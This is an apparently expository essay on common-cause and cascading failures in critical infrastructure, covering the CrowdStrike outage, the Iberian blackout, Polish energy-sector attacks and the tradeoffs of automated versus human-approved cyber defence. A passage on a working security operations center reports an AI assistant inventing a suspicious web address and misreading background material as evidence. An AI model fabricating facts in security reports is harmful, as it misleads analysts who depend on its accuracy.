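In a common-cause failure, the same fault exists in many places and something triggers it everywhere at once. This isn't strictly a cascade, because no machine brings down another, so isolating machines from each other doesn't help. In a dependency failure, one service stops because another service it needs has stopped. The chlorine alarm at the German theme park failed this way because it sent its alerts through Microsoft's email. A backup helps if it doesn't depend on the same thing. In load transfer, the parts that still work take on the failed part's load, and they fail too if the total is more than they can carry. Spare capacity and quick cuts in demand both help.

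Suppose three power lines supply a city. Each has a capacity of 100 units and carries 70, so the city receives 210. Security software detects a possible intruder in the controls of one line and isolates that line. The other two now have to carry 105 each, so their protective relays disconnect them to prevent overheating. The city loses all 210 units, whereas an assessment of the isolated line alone would have predicted a loss of 70.

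Of the system's 90 units of spare capacity, 30 were on the line that the software isolated, which left only 60 to replace the 70 that line had been carrying. In general, if n lines each carry a load L and one drops out, each of the others must carry nL / (n − 1). For three lines with a capacity of 100 each, this stays within the limit only if L is no more than about 66.7. If the software had first arranged for the city to cut its demand by 10 units, the two remaining lines would have carried exactly 100 each, and the city would have lost 10 units instead of 210.

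### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known common-cause failure in computer security began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for Falcon, its endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, to Windows computers around the world.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to Falcon's sensor, the part installed on each computer, which compares activity with patterns that CrowdStrike's engineers write. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new pattern set a specific condition for field 21. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past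 the end of its list into invalid memory and crashed. Because the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed with it.

CrowdStrike had a separate program to check new patterns before release. That program used the same mistaken definition that caused the product to fail, so it expected 21 values and approved the file.

CrowdStrike replaced the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). But many of those devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed 11,800 more, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble operating, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps*. Delta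 Air Lines later sued CrowdStrike over its losses.

Repair was slow because the sensor loads early in startup, so many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. Food Engineering's *When a Threat Detection System Becomes the ‘Threat’* explains that technicians could not fix these computers remotely because remote-access software needs a running copy of Windows. Someone had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted "safe mode", enter a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and delete the file.

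Some machines recovered without hands-on repair, though many accounts suggest that all of them needed it. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina, recorded 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Most of the workstations recovered with a restart once the corrected file was available, and 729 devices needed hands-on repair.

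Neither an AI nor a person decided to stop these computers. Falcon contains machine-learning models, but CrowdStrike describes the faulty patterns as "separate and distinct" from them. The chairman of a congressional committee asked Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, whether AI had launched the update. Meyers replied that "AI was not responsible for making any decision in that process", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Committee Examines CrowdStrike Processes in First Congressional Hearing* (2024). CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 such updates a day, and this one went to all its customers in one session.

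The outage happened because ordinary software couldn't handle a file that another program had sent it, as with Cloudflare's oversized file 16 months later, so it isn't evidence about how well AI judges threats. It shows how widely a security vendor's mistake can spread, and a vendor could distribute a badly chosen threshold or a badly trained model the same way.

### What the outage did to hospitals

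*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of the outage's effect on health care. The researchers were already scanning American hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, so they had data from before, during and after the outage. The study runs from 5 July to 3 August 2024 and covers 2,232 hospitals that use Epic, a widely used electronic health record system.

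To detect disruption, the researchers checked every three hours how many of a hospital's internet addresses responded. They counted the hospital as disrupted if that number differed from the previous two weeks' average by at least two standard deviations. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the interfaces that outside programs use to request patient records and noted which ones did not respond.

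Address scans and record interfaces showed disruption at 759 hospitals, or 34%. Of these, 460 appeared only in the address scans, 206 only in the record interfaces, and 93 in both. Some may have had an unrelated fault that day. If the counts are normally distributed, chance alone would push about 2% of hospitals, or roughly 50, below the cut-off in any one round of address scans, far fewer than the 553 that the scans found. The record interfaces averaged 6 failures a day before the outage and 10.5 a day afterwards, but had 128 on 19 July.

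Four researchers then tried to identify the purpose of 1,098 disrupted services by visiting their web addresses and reading their pages' code. They classed 239 (21.8%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing patients' records, accessing scans, monitoring fetuses and securely transferring documents between hospitals. Another 169 supported operations such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The remaining 631 either had no relevance to patients or could not be identified. Some were donation pages and test systems, so the 1,098 disruptions should not all be counted as threats to patients.

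About 58% of recoveries took less than six hours, while 7.8% took more than 48. The paper calls these cases services in one place and hospitals in another, but the percentages match the 553 hospitals that the address scans identified. Among the 52 health organisations whose record interfaces failed, the median downtime was 5.1 hours. All these times are approximate because the scans were hours apart.

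Tully and colleagues showed that the outage reached systems patients depend on, but they could not measure harm to patients directly, so their study leaves open how many were harmed. An interface that stops responding strongly suggests that a records system is down, but staff may have found another way to use it. The scans can also miss trouble inside a hospital, as at ECU Health, where the records system kept running but staff at crashed workstations couldn't reach it. The scans also have difficulty detecting services behind firewalls or in the cloud, so hospitals with simpler networks may be overrepresented.

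Some of the damage reached hospitals through companies they depended on. Tully and colleagues report that several of the largest American laboratory companies had delays or could not process results. A hospital could therefore have waited for blood tests because its laboratory had bought Falcon, even if the hospital never had.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Automatic devices, each following its own settings, helped to bring down the grid by disconnecting one power plant after another. The blackout was not a cyber incident, and no AI was involved. The Spanish government ruled out an attack, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The board chair of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, said its findings also ruled one out, according to The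 Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the report in detail, and the panel's slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), set out the sequence of events.

High voltage can damage equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect them if the voltage exceeds a set level. Many plants also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects voltage. When such a plant disconnects, the grid loses this help as well as the plant's electricity. The voltage then rises at the remaining plants, and another may disconnect.

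This differs from the example of the three lines, where the remaining lines fail because they are overloaded. In Spain, lightly loaded lines made the problem worse because voltage rises on them. As each plant disconnected, the remaining plants had to do more to hold the voltage down.

From 12:32, the voltage rose at many points on the Spanish grid. Large renewable plants had cut their output by about 500 MW. Their settings tied the reactive power they absorbed to their output, so they absorbed less just as the grid needed them to absorb more. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation with it. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW in several provinces. Including smaller losses, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. By 12:33:24, it had also lost its last link to France.

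Spain and Portugal also had automatic schemes, like Britain's, for disconnecting customers. These worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because engineers had built them mainly to handle a shortage of generation.

#### Settings that made sense for one plant

Sensible settings can combine badly, as an invented example shows. Four plants are set to disconnect at 435, 437, 439 and 441 kilovolts, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts. If the voltage briefly reaches 435, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438. The second plant then disconnects, which raises it to 441, and the third disconnects, which raises it to 444 and disconnects the fourth. All four would have stayed connected if the first plant's limit had been 440, or if its relay had waited a few seconds for the peak to pass.

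The panel found that some Spanish plants had settings that broke the rules, with limits below the required level and relays that acted instantly when they should have waited. Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates Spain's grid, asked for a review of these settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". It had an interest in drawing attention to the generators, since the Spanish government's report also criticised Red Eléctrica's planning.

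Obeying the rules would not have been enough, however, because Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts for short periods but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. An owner could follow every rule and still have a plant that disconnected at the highest voltage the grid operator considered acceptable. The panel found no single cause, and its report assigns no liability.

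Slow human action also contributed. Spain had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff had to switch them on by hand. Only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automating them. The blackout is therefore a reason to coordinate automatic actions better, but it gives operators little reason to have fewer of them.

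The power cut also disabled trains, traffic lights and telephone networks across much of the peninsula. Voice communications, many of which depended on the grid, failed at power plants and local distribution companies too, and this slowed the restart. Portugal fully restored its grid shortly after midnight and Spain at about four in the morning.

### Costs that fall outside each decision

A power plant owner who sets a cautious disconnection limit protects equipment worth millions. If the plant then disconnects too early, the owner loses some sales, but other people bear nearly all the cost of a blackout, which economists call an externality. Spain's rules gave owners little reason to consider this cost. The panel found that several large conventional generators often provided less voltage support than required, and that nothing in the rules made this expensive for them.

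Defensive software can create the same problem even when every operator is careful. Suppose five hospitals of equal size serve a region, and each emergency department can take 25% more patients than usual. If one hospital disconnects its network and closes its emergency department, the other four each receive exactly 25% more. Patients face a longer ambulance ride, which is reasonable if it stops ransomware. If two hospitals close their emergency departments, the remaining three each receive 67% more patients, which is more than they can take.

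Now suppose all five hospitals use software that isolates the network when it estimates more than a 20% chance of an attack, and each hospital chose this threshold assuming its neighbours would be open. One morning, the same suspicious file arrives at all five. The software at each estimates a 30% chance of an attack and isolates the network, and all five emergency departments close within a minute.

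Each hospital could defend its decision to its own patients, because it had evidence of an attack, it used a threshold that someone had thought about, and the expected harm of a diversion was small. But nobody could justify all five closures to a person having a heart attack that morning, because closing the fifth emergency department does many times more harm than closing the first, and none of the five calculations included that harm.

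The harm that a hospital's decision does to outsiders depends on what four other hospitals are doing in the same minute, so even a hospital that wants to account for that harm doesn't know how large it is. An ordinary externality is easier to deal with, because a factory owner can measure the smoke from one chimney and pay for the damage.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act does no harm by itself. This helps explain what the patients could complain about, but it would be harsh to blame a hospital for failing to guess, within a minute, what the others would do. The patients have a better complaint about how the hospitals configured the software, because at that stage the hospitals could have found out that all five had bought the same product and were relying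 on each other as backups. The vendor and the regional health authority could have found this out more easily, because they could see all five hospitals at once.

Disconnecting to protect one's own equipment often protects the public too. A large transformer can take a year or more to replace, and a hospital that stays connected may infect its neighbours. If an operator stays connected for the public's sake and loses the plant, the public doesn't benefit. This is a good reason not to simply tell operators to disconnect less, but it doesn't justify letting each choose its own limit, because a common rule can account for the harm from staying connected as well as the harm from disconnecting. For example, a grid code can require plants to stay connected through a short peak in voltage and allow them to disconnect if it lasts.

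### Three proposed remedies

#### Staged rollout

An obvious remedy for the CrowdStrike failure is to send each update to a few machines first. CrowdStrike now does this and gives customers more control over when they receive updates. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that security vendors in its partner programme must release updates gradually and monitor the effects.

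If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1% of its customers' machines and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, the file would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

Delaying an update leaves machines exposed to new attacks. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's figures on software flaws for which someone had published working attack code. Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 91% came under attack within 48 hours, the fastest in 35 minutes. CrowdStrike sells fast protection and has a reason to stress such numbers, but a two-hour wait would leave 99% of machines without the new patterns for longer than the fastest attackers need. Some machines must also get each update first, and putting hospitals in the last group protects them from faulty updates but exposes them longest to new attacks.

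Staging also catches only the faults that appear during the wait. The mismatch between 20 and 21 values had been on customers' computers for months, and several earlier patterns of the same type had caused no trouble. If an update makes a model give the wrong result for something that happens once a year, the rollout will finish long before anyone notices. Gradual updates would not have helped in Spain, where no update started the cascade.

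#### Different vendors

If the five hospitals bought five different products, one vendor's mistake could close at most one emergency department. Suppose a change to Windows has a 1% chance of crashing any given security product. If all five hospitals use the same product, they have a 1% chance of going down together. With five products that fail independently, the chance that at least one hospital goes down rises to about 5%, but the chance that two or more do is about 0.1%.

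The average number of closures is the same in both cases, but vendor diversity reduces harm because the region can cope with one closure but not two. Several small failures therefore do less harm than one large one. Using just two vendors would help little, since losing either would close two or three hospitals.

Meyers (2024), in *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, argues for having many customers on one platform, comparing the shared protection to "community immunity" in public health. The vendor learns from an attack on one customer how to protect all the others, and a smaller vendor would see fewer attacks. Meyers was defending his employer, whose customers included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 US states, but the benefit is real. A small hospital may also lack the staff to run anything except the most popular product.

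A better version of the proposal is to diversify within an organisation. ECU Health had recently given its clinical staff mobile phones, many of which the update didn't affect, and nurses could use them to give medication when nearby workstations were down. A hospital can diversify its devices this way without giving up the security product it prefers.

Independence is harder to achieve than it looks. The Spanish plants that disconnected had different owners and technologies, including wind, solar panels and solar heat, but they went offline together because they shared a grid and all responded to its voltage. Security products from rival companies may likewise share an operating system, a cloud provider or a list of suspicious addresses.

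#### Shared information

The five hospitals would have done better if each had known what the others were about to do. Security vendors took a step in this direction when they met with Microsoft after the outage and discussed sharing data, tools and documented procedures for releasing updates safely, according to Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024). The Iberian panel wanted grid operators to have a live view of power flows and small generators, because many rooftop solar systems had disconnected and no operator could see or control them.

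Hospitals need a live feed to know what their neighbours are doing at any moment, because vendors can't include that in procedures they share beforehand. Even with the feed, all five hospitals might see that the others are open and then close at the same time. They also need an agreed order for closing, so that the second hospital knows it must wait.

Sharing warnings can even spread a mistake. If one hospital's software wrongly marks a laboratory's address as hostile and shares the warning, every hospital that trusts it will block the laboratory. The network that protects Meyers's customers could spread this false alarm as quickly as a real one.

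More fundamentally, information doesn't change who bears the harm. A plant owner who knows exactly how much an early disconnection harms the rest of the country still has a reason to disconnect early to protect the transformer. The Iberian panel told regulators that rules alone were not enough, and that they should monitor compliance and use economic incentives and penalties.

### Would identical AI models make the same mistakes?

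Errors are correlated when one defender's mistake makes another's more likely. Suppose two hospitals each have a probability p of wrongly isolating their networks when an unfamiliar but harmless program appears. If r is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both make the mistake is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p at 1% and no correlation, both hospitals go wrong one time in 10,000. This rises to about one time in 200 with a correlation of 0.5, and one in 100 with perfect correlation. Each hospital's error rate is 1% in all three cases, so a test at a single hospital can't reveal the difference.

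Copies of the same security product were making the same mistakes long before language models. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified an essential Windows file as a virus. Computers running a common version of Windows XP quarantined the file, and many lost their network connection or restarted repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients except those with traumatic injuries. This was a false positive, unlike the CrowdStrike crash, and every affected machine made the same error because they all had the same virus definition.

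AI agents could be less alike than that. If they read each hospital's maintenance records, they might find a work order for the unfamiliar program at one site but not at another, and reach different verdicts. Hospitals can also give their agents different thresholds and permissions. Some models vary from one run to the next, so two copies could disagree even when they receive the same evidence.

Other features of AI would raise the correlation. Competing vendors may build their products on the same language model, so five seemingly independent defenders in a region may share the same weaknesses. An attacker who finds a way to make that model raise a false alarm can use it against all of them. The agents could also trigger each other. When one hospital disconnects, its neighbours' agents may treat the unexplained loss of familiar traffic as further evidence of an attack. Each disconnection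 would then make the next more likely, as it did in Spain.

CrowdStrike presented an autonomous defence product called SafeMind at its 2026 conference, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *クラウドストライク、「Fal.Con 2026」の成果を発表* (2026). A single vendor's software could soon decide on automatic responses at thousands of organisations.

Hospitals may still have reason to share a model, because the shared model may be the best one. Suppose it wrongly isolates a hospital only 0.1% of the time, compared with 1% for each of five independent alternatives. On average, the shared model causes a tenth as many wrongful closures. But 0.1% of the time it closes all five hospitals at once, and the region has more patients than it can handle. The five weaker models would close two or more hospitals about as often, but usually only two. If two closures are enough to overload the region, overload is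 about as likely with the shared model, but usually much more severe.

The region could keep the better model and limit how many hospitals may disconnect at once. The first hospital could isolate its network automatically, and any others would need approval from a regional duty officer who can see how many emergency departments are still open. Milder steps, such as isolating a single workstation, would need no approval. If the attack is real and has reached all five hospitals, the limit would leave some exposed while they wait for approval. The health authority would therefore have to decide beforehand which emergency department should stay open longest, and make sure its staff can treat patients with the network down.

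## The argument from speed and the limits of human control

A hospital that needs a duty officer's approval before it disconnects stays exposed until the officer answers. If the attack is real and fast, the wait may do more harm than a mistaken disconnection. Some people conclude that automatic defence is a duty as well as a convenience. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Some attacks on essential services do serious harm before a person can respond.
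2. Automatic action can prevent that harm.
3. Its mistakes do less harm, on average, than waiting for a person.
4. An operator responsible for other people's safety should not knowingly choose the option likely to harm them more.
5. So an operator who could use automatic action and withholds it does wrong.

The argument from speed is valid only if all its premises are about the same action. Blocking a program and closing a waterworks can both be automated, but proof that blocking a program prevents harm is almost no help in judging whether people can tolerate a waterworks being closed by mistake.

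### How fast attacks move

Security companies measure breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. It matters because an intruder who is still on one computer is much easier to contain. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and implies that it was about 48 minutes the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, gives 72 minutes from first access to data theft in the fastest cases. According to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate*, these cases are the fastest quarter of intrusions, and the figure a year earlier was 285 minutes.

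People have been slower than that when making major decisions. In 2021, Ireland's health service cut its connections two hours and 20 minutes after the first hospitals reported failed systems. Colonial Pipeline began its shutdown nearly an hour after finding the ransom note.

Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then pass their access to another group, which may install ransomware. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the figure doesn't mean that the second group did any damage within 22 seconds.

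The argument from speed is open to doubt because, in many of the cases from the same investigations, a person would have had days to act if someone had noticed the intruder. The median time intruders spent inside a network before being detected rose from 11 days to 14, and in espionage cases it was 122 days. Intrusions can become both faster and longer, because an intruder may spread within half an hour and then wait, and spies have less reason to hurry than extortionists.

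All three companies sell help against fast attacks, and their figures come from their own cases, so the averages may not hold for a typical waterworks. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks attribute the acceleration to AI, while Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches and blames most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. Still, the first premise is true if only some attacks are too fast for people, and there is good evidence that some are.

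### What the software stopped in Poland

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy the data of a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers in Poland. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national incident-response team, the attackers controlled a server that managed accounts and settings across the organisation's network. They used it to make the other computers run a wiper, a program that damages files beyond recovery. This wiper overwrote only scattered parts of each large file, which is much quicker than overwriting all of it.

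The antivirus software did not recognise the wiper, but the plant's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software detected it after it had started running. The EDR software used canaries, files that trigger an alarm when a program begins to change them. When the wiper began to change these files, the software blocked it and halted the overwriting on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a slightly different version later that day and failed again.

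This is one of the clearest public successes of automatic defence. A person would have had to notice the wiper, understand it and stop it on more than 100 machines while it was destroying their files. But the mechanism was a tripwire, which needs no trained model. The case supports letting software act without approval, but it supports letting AI do so only to the extent that the AI's action is as narrow and as easy to test as the tripwire's.

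It is also unclear how much harm the software prevented outside the organisation. It saved data, but CERT Polska describes an attack on computers in the internal network and does not establish that anyone's heating would have failed. The attackers got round the protection in places. They started one server from a separate operating system and overwrote parts of its disks. EDR software normally runs inside the server's usual operating system, so it probably could not have intervened.

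The attack may also have taken months to prepare. Someone explored the network between March and July. The EDR software detected a probable theft of login details during that time, and in late July an intruder copied the organisation's whole database of accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attackers returned in December. If they did, people could have acted months earlier and avoided the need for software to stop the attack in its last few minutes.

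#### Blocking a program and stopping a plant

EDR software can do more harm by mistakenly shutting down a heating plant in December than by mistakenly blocking a program, because people may freeze rather than lose an hour's work. Under the threshold rule, if wrongly blocking a program on 100 computers costs £20,000 and blocking a real wiper saves £980,000, the software should act when the probability of an attack exceeds 2%. If a needless shutdown of the plant does £30 million of harm and a justified one prevents £20 million of harm, the threshold is 60%. A changed canary file easily justifies blocking the program, because few harmless programs touch such files. It could still be weak grounds for turning off the heat, since a badly configured backup tool might have changed the file.

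CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a second Polish plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At about seven that same morning, attackers switched the plant's controllers into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the staff assumed that one of them had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks.

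The staff had misidentified the cause, but by about 7:30 they had begun the right repair. They returned the controllers to factory settings and reloaded the plant's programs from backups. The attackers stayed in the network until about 10:10. No customer lost heat or electricity, but the repair erased the controllers' logs, and the investigation took more than three months.

In this case, the shutdown itself caused the harm, so a defensive agent allowed to stop the turbine whenever it suspected an intruder would have caused the same harm. People stayed warm because the plant had good backups and operators who knew how to load them. A fast but milder automated response would have helped eight days earlier, on a Sunday, when the attackers scanned the plant's network. Software could have blocked the scanning device then with little risk.

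Basic precautions would have helped too. The attackers came in through a wind farm, crossed a private mobile network that let any device on it contact any other, and reached the plant through a controller that still had its default password. Because the operator had never changed that password, it is hard to argue that only an autonomous agent would have protected the plant.

### When delay costs more than a mistake

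The third premise depends on how long a mistake lasts. Suppose an attack does 10 units of harm a minute for 20 minutes and then can do no more, for a total of 200 units. The software can temporarily suspend the suspicious account, but if the account is legitimate, the suspension does one unit of harm a minute.

If an engineer reviews every hold within 20 minutes, a mistaken hold does 20 units of harm and a justified one prevents 200. The software should act when the probability of an attack exceeds 20 / (20 + 200), or about 9%. If the alarm comes at 2:10 a.m. and nobody reviews it until 6:00, a mistaken hold lasts 230 minutes and does 230 units of harm, while the benefit of a justified one stays the same. The threshold then rises to 230 / (230 + 200), or about 53%.

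In this example, the software can act on weak evidence only because a human will soon check what it did. An operator that buys an agent to replace its night shift may therefore have to make the agent more cautious. People who make the argument from speed tend instead to treat the human as the slow part that software replaces.

The fourth premise is hard for a hospital or water company to reject, since it has accepted responsibility for the people it serves. But the premise covers only two options, acting automatically and waiting. Palo Alto Networks found that wrong settings or gaps in security coverage helped the attacker in more than 90% of its cases. A utility with a small budget might protect more people by closing those gaps than by buying an agent, and it would not be wrong to do so.

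The argument is much stronger when the software is already installed and the action is mild. When antivirus software at Ireland's health service first detected the attackers' tools, it was in monitor mode, and blocking the tools would have inconvenienced at most one member of staff. Withholding automatic action was a mistake, and an operator that does the same today, with the Irish case to learn from, would have trouble defending that choice to patients.

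### Whether an approver has time to look

Requiring human approval protects the public only if the approver can examine what the software proposes. Suppose a utility gets 300 alerts a day and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 25 hours a day, more than one analyst could provide even by working around the clock. Over a year, that is more than 9,000 hours, or the work of between five and six full-time staff. An analyst working alone for eight hours would have 96 seconds for each alert.

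The queue is a problem even when there are enough staff overall. If six false alerts arrive just before a real one, a single analyst reaches the real one after 30 minutes. By then, the average criminal intruder has moved to another machine. Attackers can also create a queue by setting off a few dozen false alarms.

An analyst who has 96 seconds will probably approve whatever looks normal. The organisation can then say that a human made every decision, and a wrongly disconnected clinic can hold someone responsible, but the clinic is no safer than it would be under full automation. It may be less safe, because managers who trust the analyst's review may allow the software to propose harsher steps.

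Analysts need less time if they approve actions instead of reading every alert. If the software proposes a step for 12 of the 300 alerts, reviewing those steps takes the analyst an hour a day. Under human supervision, in which the software takes the 12 steps and the analyst checks them afterwards, the review still takes an hour but doesn't delay the response. Nobody looks at the other 288 alerts in either case, so both approaches depend on the software being right to ignore them.

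### What analysts do with AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Studies of pilots or doctors are therefore only a rough guide to how security staff behave.

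*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 52 worked alone. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the most suspicious emails first. A third group got the emails in that order but didn't know that an AI was involved. Analysts earned more for speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying an attack was worth four times as much as correctly clearing an email.

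The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added two false verdicts to each queue. One labeled a harmless email "malicious", and the other labeled an attack "not malicious", with a plausible explanation borrowed from a similar harmless email. The table compares the analysts who saw the advice with those who worked alone.

| Email and the agent's verdict | Analysts with advice | Analysts alone |
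|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | 88% judged it malicious | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | 86% judged it harmless | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% judged it malicious | 48% |
| Attack, wrongly called harmless | 46% judged it harmless | 17% |

The worrying result is in the last row, where analysts missed an attack far more often when the agent labeled it harmless. The differences in the first and third rows could easily be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the agent led analysts to see attacks that weren't there, a mistake they often made without it.

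The 46% figure warrants caution because each analyst saw only one such email, and the group with advice saw it after the obvious attacks, among mostly harmless messages, which may have made them less alert. The trial also did not test how analysts respond after a year of working with an agent that is nearly always right.

#### A bargain that depends on the stakes

The analysts had good reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them, accurately, that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Each queue had 20 emails with that verdict, and on those the agent's advice led to about four fewer false alarms and 0.29 more missed attacks. Relying on it was therefore worthwhile as long as a missed attack was less than about 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. The trial's four-to-one scoring met that condition. A water company may well not meet it, because a false alarm there wastes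 a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a missed attack could reach the chlorine controls.

Bono draws the opposite lesson, that analysts should stop reviewing the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Analysts who worked this way with an agent that makes no mistakes found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute of work. This seems sensible for phishing emails. But even the analysts who saw the false verdict caught 54% of the attacks the agent had missed, and those who had no advice caught 83%. Without review, they would catch none of them. An infrastructure operator could give analysts a random sample of the cleared alerts with the verdict hidden.

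The trial also suggests roughly how human approval would affect proposed disconnections. Suppose an agent proposes 100, of which 80 are justified. If analysts decide as they did with the emails, they will reject 46% of the 20 mistaken proposals, which keeps about nine uncompromised machines online. They will also reject 12% of the 80 justified ones, which leaves nearly ten real attackers connected. Even ignoring the delay, approval is then worth having only if a wrongful disconnection is at least slightly more harmful than a missed attack. This is often true of a dosing controller but seldom of an office laptop. The trial tested emails, and an analyst might think harder about a controller, so no decision should rest on the exact figures. The tradeoff probably carries over, though, because any check that stops some mistakes will also stop some correct actions.

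#### Evidence from a working SOC

Analysts sometimes overrule an AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied an AI assistant in a working security operations center. On seven tickets, the assistant classified the activity as malicious in its draft, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the assistant. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such sites, and the alert linked to an example of this malware as background reading. The assistant treated the example as if it were related to this computer.

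On another ticket, the assistant named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught the fabrication, and the study concludes that the analysts had stayed vigilant. That is encouraging, but the fabrications analysts caught don't show how many they missed, so Bono's planted mistakes are more informative.

Better design may help, although explanations can make people trust a machine more than they should. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An analyst can easily check the claim "This contractor has no work order", but a paragraph on why a pattern of traffic resembles an intrusion is harder to check. Asking analysts to decide before they see the advice also reduces overreliance, though *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that it may push experienced analysts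 into ignoring good advice. Its own design gives evidence for and against each type of attack without making a recommendation. It is uncertain how much any of this helps in a real SOC. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies examine how such displays affect analysts' decisions, particularly when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

#### Forgetting how to do it by hand

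An operator who can stop the software but can't run the plant without it has little real control. Colonial had lost much of its skill at manual operation, though AI was not the cause. The staff at the smaller Polish plant still knew how to rebuild their controllers, which probably kept their customers from losing heat that morning.

Automation may wear such skills away because it handles the routine cases in which people would have practised. People are left with the hard cases, which arise when the software has failed or an attacker has switched it off. A utility can schedule shifts without the agent, but these cost money and make defence slower on those days. Staff also need to use the shifts to practise manual tasks such as dosing chlorine, which they don't learn by approving the agent's actions.

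### What the official guidance asks for

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate addresses loss of skill by telling operators to keep staff able to work without AI and to train them to check its output against other evidence, including temperature sensors and their own senses. These are reasonable precautions, but the guidance gives no measurements of how quickly skills fade.

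The guidance advises operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is in the loop. It warns that problems with such systems can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI changes control logic, operators should build in points where a person must intervene, such as when a reading crosses a safety limit.

It also requires that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they make that switch, and plan how to bypass or replace it during an incident. A utility that follows this advice has a better way to handle a misbehaving agent than shutting down every system the agent touches.

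The agencies' firmest statement is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible falsehoods and may not be reliable enough. The agencies mean physical safety, so their statement doesn't forbid letting a language model lock an office account. But a security decision can turn out to be a safety decision too, for example when an isolated workstation has the only screen that shows a boiler's pressure.

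The guidance is voluntary, and companies that sell AI security products, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. It is also a year old, and models have improved greatly since. Better models weaken the argument about reliability more than the argument for a fallback, since even a very reliable agent can lose its network connection or receive false data.

### Matching oversight to consequences

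Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, start from what a mistake would do instead of from the kind of technology. They propose four modes of oversight and expect an operator to switch between them:

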